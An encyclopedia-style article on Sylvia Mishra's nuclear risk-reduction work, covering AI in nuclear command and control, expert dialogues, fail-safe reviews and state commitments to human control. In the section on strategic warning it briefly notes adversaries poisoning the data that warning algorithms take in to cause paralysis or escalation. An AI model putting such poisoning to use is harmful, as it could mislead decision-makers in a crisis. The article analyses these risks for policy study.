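# Sylvia Mishra's proposals for nuclear risk reduction and norms on military AI

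## Sylvia Mishra's work and the nuclear risks it addresses

Sylvia Mishra is a nuclear policy researcher who studies how nuclear-armed states can avoid unintended war, and how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect that risk. Her early work was on South Asia. At the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, she studied defence and security ties between India and the United States, according to the European Leadership Network. In a 2017 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, she argued that stability in the Indian Ocean depended on the two countries working together.

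By 2021 Mishra was New Tech Nuclear Officer at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based group of past and present European leaders. There she co-wrote reports on how "emerging and disruptive technologies" (the policy term for AI, cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and the like) affect nuclear decisions. She then moved to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, where she is now Director of Nuclear Policy. Her IST staff profile, *Sylvia Mishra*, lists projects on crisis communications, risk reduction and AI in nuclear weapons systems, and a doctorate in progress at King's College London.

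### Basic concepts

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five of them, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Diplomats call these five the P5. The other members of the treaty promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the P5 promise in return to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An agreement among the P5 therefore leaves out four nuclear-armed states, including the neighbouring rivals India and Pakistan.

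Nuclear risk reduction means making nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting the number of weapons. A hotline, for example, reduces risk but does not remove any warheads, which is why many states without nuclear weapons distrust the approach. Mishra (2023), in *Nuclear Crisis Communications*, reports the objection of Sri Lanka, South Africa and others that risk reduction cannot substitute for disarmament and should not become an "end in itself". They would accept better communications as an interim step. Mishra answers that such measures can add momentum to talks among the P5. That is a reasonable case for starting with hotlines, but it does not answer the objection, because talks can gain momentum while arsenals grow. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their forces, including by deploying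 more strategic weapons.

Confidence-building measures help rivals read each other's intentions correctly. Examples include hotlines and the lists that India and Pakistan exchange each year of nuclear facilities they have agreed not to attack. Ideas for such measures often come from Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials from different countries. Participants cannot commit their governments, so they can speak freely, but their agreements are not binding.

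Most of Mishra's recent work concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a July 2025 IST primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, cites an estimate of more than 200 separate systems in the American version, on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 must ensure that the weapons always work when a legitimate leader gives the order and never work otherwise, two demands that are in tension. Warning systems face a similar tension between false positives, which report attacks that are not happening, and false negatives, which miss real ones. Making an alarm more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives, unless the detector gets better at telling real attacks from harmless events. The case for AI in early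 warning depends on AI making detectors better at this.

States solve these problems differently. Saltini and her co-authors describe American and Russian networks that date from the Cold War and that engineers must modernise without switching them off. China has a simpler system and less old hardware to work around. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which tightens control but raises the worry that a single strike or fault could disable much of the system. Many American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, a condition specialists call entanglement. An opponent who blinds a satellite to win a conventional battle may seem to be preparing a nuclear strike.

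### Three places where AI could enter

The July primer concentrates on strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), an interview about the primer, Mishra explained that she and her colleagues expect these subsystems to incorporate the most AI and create the most risk. The primer focuses on what AI could add and has little on how it might fail, so this section has to rely largely on other sources for the possible failures.

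Strategic warning is the detection of a possible attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, ground radars track objects in flight, and aircraft fill the gaps. In the United States, as Saltini and colleagues explain, an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, a rule known as dual phenomenology. AI could combine the feeds faster, pick out unusual activity and help to separate warheads from decoys. In the interview, Mishra fears that software could wrongly report anything from a change in a rival's posture to an impending attack, giving a state a reason to use nuclear weapons first or to retaliate for an attack that never happened. An enemy might also cause such an error on purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes attackers who poison the data that algorithms take in, leading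 to paralysis or unintended escalation. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train a model on, so they must rely on tests, simulations and past false alarms.

Decision-support systems turn this information into a form a commander can use. Existing software calculates trajectories, likely impact points and the time remaining, checks the tracks against intelligence files and monitors the readiness of a state's own forces. It can also compose an authenticated order once a person has decided. AI could go further and recommend courses of action within moments.

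Part of the danger lies in how people respond to AI decision aids. *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control* (Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey, 2021) reports workshop participants' concern that the flood of data could overwhelm leaders and encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer because a machine gave it. In a 2023 study by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which included a tabletop exercise, participants instead discounted what AI decision aids told them. Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, reported in the institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) that NC3 operators were reluctant to adopt powerful new tools because they doubted the data. An exercise cannot show which habit would prevail in a real crisis, where users had only minutes to decide and the tool had been right for years. Either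 habit would defeat the purpose of the aid, because users would not be separating its good advice from its bad.

Adaptive targeting means revising the list of targets as new intelligence arrives. AI could re-rank targets continuously and draft alternative strike plans, which officers would review before anyone acted on them. Because targeting uses the outputs of warning and decision support, a mistake in either can change the target list. Officers can inspect the data behind the list, but that helps little if the data contain the same mistake. Even a system that works perfectly can do harm, because if one side becomes good at finding the other's mobile missile launchers, the other side has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

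### Old automation and "novel" AI

Automation in nuclear command and control is decades old. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, then checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. In a second primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) aim to distinguish that history from what is new.

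Mishra and Reiner class the tools now used in nuclear command, control and communications as narrow AI, meaning software for one bounded task. Missile warning systems, for example, apply fixed rules to sensor data to identify a launch and its path, then send the result to operators for checking. Planners have preferred deterministic software, in which the same input always gives the same output, because engineers can predict and verify what it will do. A newer example is Pathfinder, which the North American air defence command uses to combine data from more than 300 sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. Mishra and Reiner use "novel" AI to mean systems that plan, reason and carry out long tasks on their own, sometimes as teams of cooperating agents. They deliberately left out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They also list what might slow adoption: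 software that an enemy can fool, poor performance when communications break down, scarce military training data, exposure to hacking, and slow military institutions.

The division is useful, but its categories are less distinct than they appear. Mishra and Reiner commend expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement, for being deterministic, but also say that they improve with experience. A program that keeps learning will not always give the same answer to the same input. Their narrow category also includes deep neural networks, whose answers engineers often cannot trace back to any rule. Some of the opacity that people fear from AI agents could therefore come with much more limited software.

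In the interview Mishra called AI integration "an unavoidable reality" in many of the capabilities that feed NC3, including threat detection, tracking and the sifting of intelligence. The July primer goes further and calls it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. Its evidence includes statements by US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with US nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratory work proves little, since testing a model there is very different from installing it in a warning centre. The primer also predicts that the next version of one naval data link will include AI, although the contractor's description does not mention it. It acknowledges that much of the subject is secret and that its authors "connected the dots". Two months later Mishra and Reiner made the safer claim that AI in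 NC3 to date was still primarily narrow. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, met the same secrecy when it surveyed China, India and the United States, and had to rely on technical, media and industry reports where official positions were unclear.

Mishra worries most about competition. She told her interviewer that states could "race to the bottom", each adding AI because it sees military advantage, with little idea of what its rivals are doing and no agreed way to test whether the algorithms are robust. American adoption has sped up. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, but by 2025 the head of Strategic Command was telling Congress that AI was central to modernising NC3. A race would also require each side to be reacting to the other. SIPRI found that Chinese technical journals examine American advances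 in generative AI, which hints at such a reaction but does not show that China is copying the technology into its nuclear systems.

### An ambiguous warning, step by step

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers, and it simplifies real procedures.

If two nuclear-armed states were fighting a conventional war, one side's infrared satellite might detect a bright heat source near the other's missile base. The source could be a nuclear missile, a conventional one, a fuel fire or sunlight on high cloud. Sunlight on cloud caused a false alarm in the Soviet satellite warning system in 1983, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it false. An AI classifier could compare the signal with thousands of earlier ones in a second and rule out sunlight. It could also match the signal to the wrong pattern, and it cannot determine what kind of warhead a missile carries.

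A radar then has to confirm the launch. Suppose that each sensor wrongly reports a launch in one doubtful case in a thousand, and that their errors are independent. Both will be wrong together in one case in a million, which is why two are required. Now suppose that a single AI model interprets both feeds and is biased towards "launch" because a war is on. The errors are no longer independent, and in the worst case the chance of a double false alarm rises to one in a thousand, although the screen still shows two confirmations.

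At the command centre, an analyst receives one fused picture showing a track, a predicted impact point and a countdown. The software has saved minutes of work, but if it has reduced conflicting evidence to a single confidence score, the analyst may never learn that the radar return was weak. A commentary from the Irregular Warfare Center similarly describes today's systems as more confident and more opaque than Petrov's console.

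The leader hears about the apparent attack with perhaps ten minutes left. A decision aid offers several responses, and the targeting software has already re-ranked its list on the assumption that the attack is real. The options are therefore based on an attack that is still unconfirmed, and they may not include waiting for the next radar pass. The minutes saved earlier help only if the leader can use them to think, but a government used to faster software might plan for a faster decision instead.

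A leader's obvious check would be to call the other side, but that works only if the leader can trust the voice on the line. In *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*, Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey (2021) imagine a Cuban missile crisis with deepfakes, in which ten Khrushchevs make contradictory statements and the American president has to work out which one is real.

### Who speaks in which text

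Mishra alone wrote the January 2023 paper on crisis communications, and the answers in the July 2025 interview are hers. The paper is advocacy as well as analysis because it recommends CATALINK, a crisis messaging system that her employer designed. She wrote the two primers with Reiner, and the July one also with Alice Saltini, and neither text distinguishes her opinions from theirs. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) prepared both primers for its April 2025 workshop. The workshop scenarios, in IST's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), are by Mishra, Reiner and Doug Randall, and come with a warning not to read them as fact.

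Attributing proposals in the ELN reports to Mishra takes more care. Most of the June 2021 report records what workshop participants said, often with the phrase "participants agreed", so a proposal in it is not necessarily hers. The March 2021 report, with Katarzyna Kubiak as chief editor and Mishra and Graham Stacey as co-editors, also grew out of a workshop but carries a notice that it does not reflect the views of individual participants. Its arguments are the editors' own, except where they quote or report a participant.

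## Expert dialogues through the ELN, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and IST

Many of the ideas in Mishra's reports came out of workshops. Diplomats classify such meetings by track. Track 1 refers to official talks between governments, Track 2 to unofficial talks among experts, and Track 1.5 to talks that include both serving officials and unofficial experts. The boundaries are loose. For example, CSIS (2026) labels its dialogue among American, British and French specialists Track 2, and most of its members are former senior officials, but serving officials from all three governments have routinely taken part since it began in 2009.

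### How an idea gets from a workshop to a government

Organisers invite former officials because they understand how ministries decide and often still know people there. Technologists can judge whether a proposed safeguard would work. An official in formal negotiations speaks for a state, so the other side can treat even a tentative suggestion as an offer. Off the record, the same official can try out an idea, hear a rival's objections and drop it without embarrassment. Former American and Chinese officials met on these terms in Guizhou province in October 2025, the fifteenth in an annual series of meetings, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*.

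Secrecy is a harder problem, because people who know how nuclear command systems work are not allowed to discuss them. Organisers often use invented scenarios instead. Participants then reach conclusions about an imaginary system, and only those with clearances can judge how closely it resembles the real one.

A finding then has to reach someone with authority. Serving officials may take it back to their own offices, or the organisers may write a summary without names and brief a ministry themselves. In China, a delegation from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit group, both attended a workshop and met Foreign Ministry representatives, according to *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing*. The delegation included a former head of US Strategic Command.

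### The ELN workshops of 2021

The ELN began with a small online pilot in January 2021, run with the Oracle Partnership, a foresight consultancy. Former high-level nuclear decision-makers and current officials worked through a worst-case scenario in which several new technologies affected a nuclear decision at once. Kubiak and colleagues, with Mishra as co-editor, published the results in March, aiming to list research questions rather than offer solutions. They mainly argued that experts who study AI, cyber weapons and deepfakes separately will miss the dangers that arise when these interact.

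Some participants thought nuclear weapons were more likely to be used because of misinterpretation or miscalculation than in a deliberate strategic attack. The editors paid special attention to non-strategic weapons, which are generally shorter-range arms for use in a regional war. They wrote that if governments could not protect decisions about these weapons from the effects of new technology, governments might have to consider removing the risk altogether. The editors did not say how, though withdrawing the weapons would be the obvious way.

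The second workshop, on 22-23 March, was much larger. The German Federal Foreign Office was a partner and paid for it, and 78 people attended on the first day and 69 on the second. One stated aim was to teach government and military participants about the technologies. Mishra and colleagues describe four panels:

- new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and the difficulty of limiting them by treaty;
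- the combined effect of new technologies on people making nuclear decisions;
- lessons from companies that already use several of these technologies together;
- ways in which the same technologies could help arms control.

Participants in the panel on companies compared nuclear decision-makers with financial executives, who also face too much information, and command systems with biotechnology production lines, which firms must protect from sabotage. The comparison with finance is limited because a bank can learn from thousands of trading days and survive many errors, while nobody has a comparable record of nuclear crises. The arms control panel gave more practical examples, such as image-search software that recognises missile transporters and blockchain records that make it harder to falsify data on stored nuclear material.

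The workshop also produced recommendations on human control, attacks on command systems and talks among the P5. The summary does not include how many participants held these views, so "participants agreed" could refer to nearly everyone or to the most vocal people on one panel.

In September 2021 the ELN consulted "emerging experts" in partnership with the Oracle Partnership, the British think tank BASIC and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. The foundation and the German Foreign Office provided the funding. The European Leadership Network's *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2021), published that December, lists risks including crises that escalate in unpredictable jumps, militaries that deploy technology too early, and leaders who do not know whether they are still in the decision loop. Attackers may also be hard to identify, and public pressure at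 home may narrow a leader's choices. The remedies include clearer statements of intent, open lines of communication, training for a more diverse group of decision-makers and closer contact between policymakers and technologists.

The list of remedies includes a warning not to assume that everybody wants to reduce risks. The warning deserves more emphasis, because most of the other remedies depend on that assumption. A state that gains leverage from its rivals' fear of war has little reason to clarify its intentions.

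The ELN named no author in its announcement of the December report. Mishra held the network's post on new technology and nuclear weapons that June, so she may have worked on the report, but the announcement is not enough to credit its findings to her.

### IST's exercise of April 2025

Mishra was one of four people who designed the next major workshop, which IST held in Washington on 10 April 2025. More than 60 people attended, including Pentagon officials responsible for NC3, retired generals and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Palantir. The organisers asked how integrating "novel" AI into NC3 over the next five years would change deterrence and strategic stability, a condition in which no side has a strong reason to strike first.

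The designers started from two uncertainties, how much AI states would put into NC3 and what rules they would agree on. From these the Institute for Security and Technology built four imaginary futures:

- In the "AI Stability Zone", AI is widespread but states accept strict rules, including a ban on AI changing or recommending nuclear target lists on its own.
- In the "AI Arms Race", AI is just as widespread and there are no agreed rules.
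- In "Human-Controlled Stability", states keep AI out of nuclear decisions and use it for tasks such as maintenance and logistics.
- In "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China are cautious while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea adopt AI with few restraints.

Groups had to name eight to ten decisions or events that would lead to their future by 2030. They then discussed safeguards, unintended consequences and ways to gain military advantage while reducing risk. Their instructions were not to "fight the scenario". This rule keeps a one-day meeting moving but also discourages participants from objecting that a future is implausible.

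In both of the stable futures, states adopt restraint only after AI errors have nearly caused disaster. Mishra's policy work asks governments to agree on limits before a close call, but they do so in none of the fictional scenarios.

In *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), IST concluded that stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. It also concluded that policymakers, soldiers and engineers need war games that test decision aids under pressure, and that no existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of AI in military systems, let alone in NC3. IST did not say how many participants shared each conclusion. It also designs war games, so it has an interest in calling for more of them.

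The same announcement described the next phase, which Mishra leads. An executive committee of senior policy and technical figures will guide four working groups on competition between states, global perspectives, the technical development of AI, and norms and governance. IST intends their recommendations for the Pentagon, Strategic Command, the National Security Council, other nuclear-armed governments and AI companies.

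### A training programme for nuclear specialists

In February 2026 IST also launched the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a part-time training programme for mid-career nuclear policy professionals. Sahil Shah, an IST adviser, leads it, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, gave it $400,000. *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) explains that policy debates were moving faster than practitioners were gaining direct experience of how developers build, test and deploy AI.

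The cohort met for five days in the San Francisco Bay Area in July. IST planned the week to teach the basics of modern AI through contact with developers, and Mishra discusses its design in *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (2026). The wider programme includes demonstrations of AI systems and evaluation methods, and exercises on early warning, escalation, verification and crisis communications. Participants also attend monthly online seminars and work on policy projects in small groups alongside their jobs. IST is recruiting a 2027 cohort.

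This approach may influence policy more directly than a workshop report, because some participants can use what they learn without first persuading a minister. *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists the 26 members of the first cohort, including people who brief generals on nuclear options and manage secure communication lines at the State Department.

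### The fail-safe workshops and Mishra's link with APLN

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), based in Seoul, brings together former officials and experts from across the region. Mishra's only known contribution is a commentary, *The Nuclear Risk Reduction Approach*, which defends risk reduction after the 2022 NPT review conference. Neither the commentary's author note nor her IST biography lists a post at APLN.

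APLN and the ELN later ran a series of workshops on a closely related subject, nuclear "fail-safe" reviews. Mishra does not appear in the summaries of those meetings or in APLN's history of the project in *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific* (2025), so there is no basis for crediting the workshops to her.

A nuclear fail-safe is a safeguard against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. In a fail-safe review, a government asks experts who do not run its nuclear forces to look for weaknesses in everything from staff vetting to command systems. The government can keep the results secret and needs no treaty or foreign inspectors. The model is an American review of 1990–92, which Senator Sam Nunn initiated. Nunn later co-founded NTI, and in March 2020 he proposed that every nuclear-armed state conduct such a review. Congress ordered a second American review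 in December 2021, and it ended in 2024.

With NTI's support, the two networks took the idea to five other nuclear-armed states. At the first meeting, in Beijing in October 2024, participants discussed how to translate "fail-safe", which has no easy Chinese equivalent. They compared four candidates, one of which meant managing the consequences of nuclear accidents rather than preventing them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), participants wanted a concise definition in military terms that political and military leaders would understand.

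French and British officials were confident in their existing arrangements. In Paris, officials described a system of government control in which the unit that carries out some of the checks does not answer to the chief of staff. *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records that they saw no immediate need for an independent review. In London, officials opposed an American-style review because Britain has only one nuclear weapon system and already has a continuous in-house review and an annual check by the United States. They conceded that outsiders could, in theory, "review the reviewers", which would be awkward to say in a formal negotiation. NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) concludes that Britain is unlikely to change its position in the short term.

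Indian participants in New Delhi generally accepted the value of independent reviews but argued that their country's risks were lower. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it can keep its forces on low alert and its weapons "de-mated", with warheads stored apart from missiles. *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) also reports their view that differences in technology should affect how often a state holds reviews.

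Talks with Pakistani experts began online in March 2025 and resumed in May 2026. At the second meeting, participants discussed smaller reviews of one technology at a time and suggested that the AI section of the American review might need one, given how much AI had changed since 2024. *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) adds that only a few people in Pakistan's nuclear establishment see the risks across the whole system from day to day, which is a good argument for a review that covers several institutions.

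### Do the meetings change policy?

The evidence so far shows more contact between experts and officials but little change in policy. None of the fail-safe summaries mentions a government commissioning an independent review because of the talks. The idea's clearest policy success is the American review, which Congress ordered 21 months after Nunn's proposal. His advocacy may well have helped, but the review is not evidence that the workshops work, because they began only in 2024.

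The organisers can cite smaller gains. The Pakistani dialogue rose to Track 1.5 in its second year. *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports that American participants at the second Beijing meeting, in October 2025, were invited to an arms control forum hosted by China's defence ministry. These gains suggest access, which is necessary for influence, but officials may still not take the experts' advice.

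There is less evidence that Mishra's own workshops influenced governments. The ELN wrote up its 2021 meetings within months, too soon to show any effect on governments, and the documented result of IST's exercise is a larger research programme. Officials who borrow an idea from an off-the-record meeting cannot easily say where it came from, so it is hard to prove whether the workshops had any influence.

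The narrow range of voices is a more visible weakness. Every guest named in the Institute for Security and Technology's account of the April exercise had worked for the US government or an American company, except the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Yet one scenario cast Russia, Pakistan and North Korea as the reckless states. A Pakistani officer might have disputed that description or explained what would push Pakistan to act recklessly. In the training programme, 20 of the 26 members came from the US government, its nuclear laboratories and plants, or a research centre that it funds. No member came from a Chinese, Russian, Indian or Pakistani institution.

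The fail-safe project did better but also has gaps. The European Leadership Network had planned outreach in Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, but none of the published workshops took place there. Shatabhisha Shetty, APLN's executive director, wrote in *Asia-Pacific Nuclear Nexus in 2024* (2024) that Western perspectives had historically driven nuclear policy discussions.

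Government funding is a separate concern. Germany has no nuclear weapons but relies on NATO's, and its Foreign Office was a partner in and funder of the March 2021 workshop. A ministry in that position can influence which questions organisers ask, even if it does not influence the answers. It also has a reason to read the report, which helps ideas reach officials. The ELN states that its reports represent their authors' views, and nothing in them shows that the ministry dictated a conclusion.

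Private funding does not remove the problem. Longview Philanthropy funds IST's work on AI and NC3, and a Longview staff member joined the training cohort. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation paid for the fail-safe project, as APLN acknowledges in *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. In that project, the organisers' aim matters more than the funder's, because the ELN said at the outset that it would "campaign" for reviews. It is therefore weak evidence that workshop participants agreed reviews are valuable, and the British and French objections are more informative.

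The organisers reply that their methods suit a period when governments are barely talking. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese bodies held expert talks on nuclear security at a centre that the Chinese and US governments had opened a decade earlier. *NTI, CACDA, and SNSTC Identify Opportunities for China-U.S. Cooperation on Nuclear Security* (2026) explains that strategic competition had derailed official engagement. Participants in the fail-safe meetings warned that reviews were no substitute for arms control, and noted that the United States took several years to carry out its first review's recommendations.

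IST explained the narrowness of its training cohort by saying that this was a first attempt and that it preferred applicants from the United States and its allies and partners. It said it hoped to broaden the next intake. Mishra argued for the programme on the grounds that nuclear policy urgently needs more people who also understand AI. It is fair to ask for patience, but for the first few years it is hard to tell slow progress from none. Outsiders could at least measure NTI's campaign by counting the states that announce an independent review. IST set no comparable measure when it announced its working groups.

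## Commitments to human control and against attacks on command systems

After the ELN workshop of March 2021, Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey published a summary that includes three norms for nuclear-armed states. Under these norms, governments would keep people in control of nuclear decisions, refrain from massive cyberattacks on an opponent's command systems, and avoid entangling nuclear systems with conventional ones.

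### What the June 2021 report recommended

Human control had the widest support. Mishra and colleagues record that participants "unanimously agreed" that losing it could prove disastrous. Few people would dispute this, though, and participants did not agree on what governments should do. Several experts called it essential to keep people in the decision loop. Some wanted nuclear-armed states to agree to shield the decision process from AI. The panel on complexity, by contrast, concluded that technology "cannot be un-invented and should not be stigmatised".

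Both the account of that panel and the report's conclusions warn that people will struggle to keep up with the flow of information. The conclusions add that human control may therefore not be possible in future. A leader who cannot absorb the data without software must either depend on the software or decide without the information. The report recommends closer links between decision-makers and technology designers, and continuous training for leaders. Training can teach leaders when to distrust a tool, but it does not increase the amount they can read in ten minutes.

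Panel participants wanted opponents to agree not to use cyber weapons to interfere with nuclear command and control. The conclusions extend this protection to conventional command systems but rule out only "massive" attacks. The wider scope makes sense because many systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, but it also makes the agreement much harder to accept, since disrupting an enemy's conventional command is a central aim in war.

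The word "massive" would still allow smaller intrusions, which can also be dangerous. A defender who finds hostile code in a warning network cannot easily tell whether a spy or a saboteur put it there. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for SIPRI, describes a dialogue in which Chinese and American experts listed the main cyber risks to stability, including spying on nuclear command networks, attacks on systems with both military and civilian uses, and operations by third parties hoping to provoke a conflict.

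Participants asked governments to avoid entanglement "to the extent possible". The war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 showed why this matters. Indian cruise missiles struck the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, which is close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A ban on cyberattacks would not have covered that strike, but it would have been less alarming if the air base had been farther from the command centres.

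Workshop participants made these recommendations, and Mishra's own later comments are more cautious. In her July 2025 interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, she described the central debate as how far to integrate AI and "what constitutes meaningful human control" as people and machines work more closely together, but she did not define such control. She also complained that governments had produced little political action or joint strategy despite discussion of limits and codes of conduct.

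### How a promise can work without inspection

A declaratory commitment is a state's public promise about its own conduct, usually with no way to verify it. Human control is especially hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but whether a launch requires a person's approval may depend on a few lines of software, which engineers could change after an inspection. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists five principles for using AI responsibly in this field, including meaningful human control and the difficulty of verification.

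A promise of human control can still affect what a government buys. Once it is official policy, officials can require contractors to build in a human approval step and reject designs without one. The Biden administration included the promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, Congress then wrote a version into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, and the Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026. This record would make it harder for a future president to drop the promise quietly. The promise may not have changed much in practice, however, because the American, British and French governments described human control in 2022 as "long-standing policy".

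The commitment to human control should also affect training. Crews and leaders have to practise making decisions themselves, including rejecting what the software recommends, because a military that never practises overrides in its exercises has little reason to expect one in a crisis.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. A government that expects its rival's forces to respond automatically has a reason to automate its own. The rival's public promise to keep humans in control may reassure it, provided that breaking the promise would have damaging consequences, such as exposure by insiders or a quarrel with allies. Such consequences matter more during the years when engineers are designing the system than in the last hour of a crisis, when they would probably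 count for little.

The promise of human control fails when a person formally decides but depends on machines for the warning, the assessment and the options. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, cites press reports about Project Maven, an American system that identifies targets for conventional strikes. An operator could reportedly approve as many as 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Ford, a former senior US arms control official, cautions that he cannot judge such reports from outside and that the system may make people better at the job. A nuclear decision would get far more attention than one target on a long list, but a president with only a few minutes would have the same difficulty checking machine-made options.

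Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that meaningful human control should extend to decision-support systems. Such systems leave people with formal authority but can reduce their actual role in decisions when time is short and the software is opaque. One of their examples is nuclear early warning.

### What governments have promised

In a working paper of 29 July 2022 for that year's NPT review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P3) jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters most, because it could extend the commitment to warnings and advice as well as the launch order. The passage does not mention AI, as Shanahan points out, although Britain had linked human control to AI in a defence strategy the month before.

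The United States then tried to include almost the same sentence in its 2023 political declaration on military AI, a non-binding text that it invited other states to support, but the final version left it out. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons feared that stressing human control might legitimise a human decision to use them. The wording returned in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The P3 and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

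In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This extended the commitment to China, but the wording is narrower than the P3's. Both governments could let software issue the warning, assess the attack and draw up the options without breaking the commitment, as long as a person made the final choice.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from seven nuclear-armed states, but none from Israel or North Korea.

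| State | Statement on human control | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases (May 2026) | Informing and executing the president's decisions |
| United Kingdom | "Human political control" at all times (June 2022), plus the P3 paper | Nuclear weapons generally, and actions that inform or execute decisions |
| France | The P3 paper, cited again in its 2026 NPT report | Actions that inform or execute decisions |
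| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" (2026) | The nuclear field generally |
| China | The statement with Biden (2024), and a white paper (2025) | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and "all relevant weapons systems" |
| India | Decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control", plus the 2024 blueprint | Decisions on nuclear use, and actions that inform or execute them |

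There is no evidence that Mishra's work prompted any of these promises. The idea had powerful backers before the ELN workshop. In January 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association.

### The UN vote of December 2025

States without nuclear weapons tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard through UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to implement this principle and to report on them voluntarily where national security allowed. The resolution is not legally binding and contains no commitment against attacking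 command systems.

The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). China, India and Pakistan abstained.

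Several of these governments had already promised human control, and the resolution quotes the Biden-Xi statement and the Franco-British wording. One likely reason for their reluctance is that the resolution goes beyond a promise that a person will make the decision. It also calls on states to accept oversight of the whole command network and publish how that oversight works.

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, summarises the governments' other explanations. Russia considered an Assembly debate premature before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the issue among themselves. The P3 objected, correctly, that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification. But this is a weak reason for voting against it, because China had a similar objection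 and only abstained. Pakistan argued that the text ignored AI risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear-armed states manage and disclose their systems.

The American vote also fitted a broader change in policy. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation warned that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

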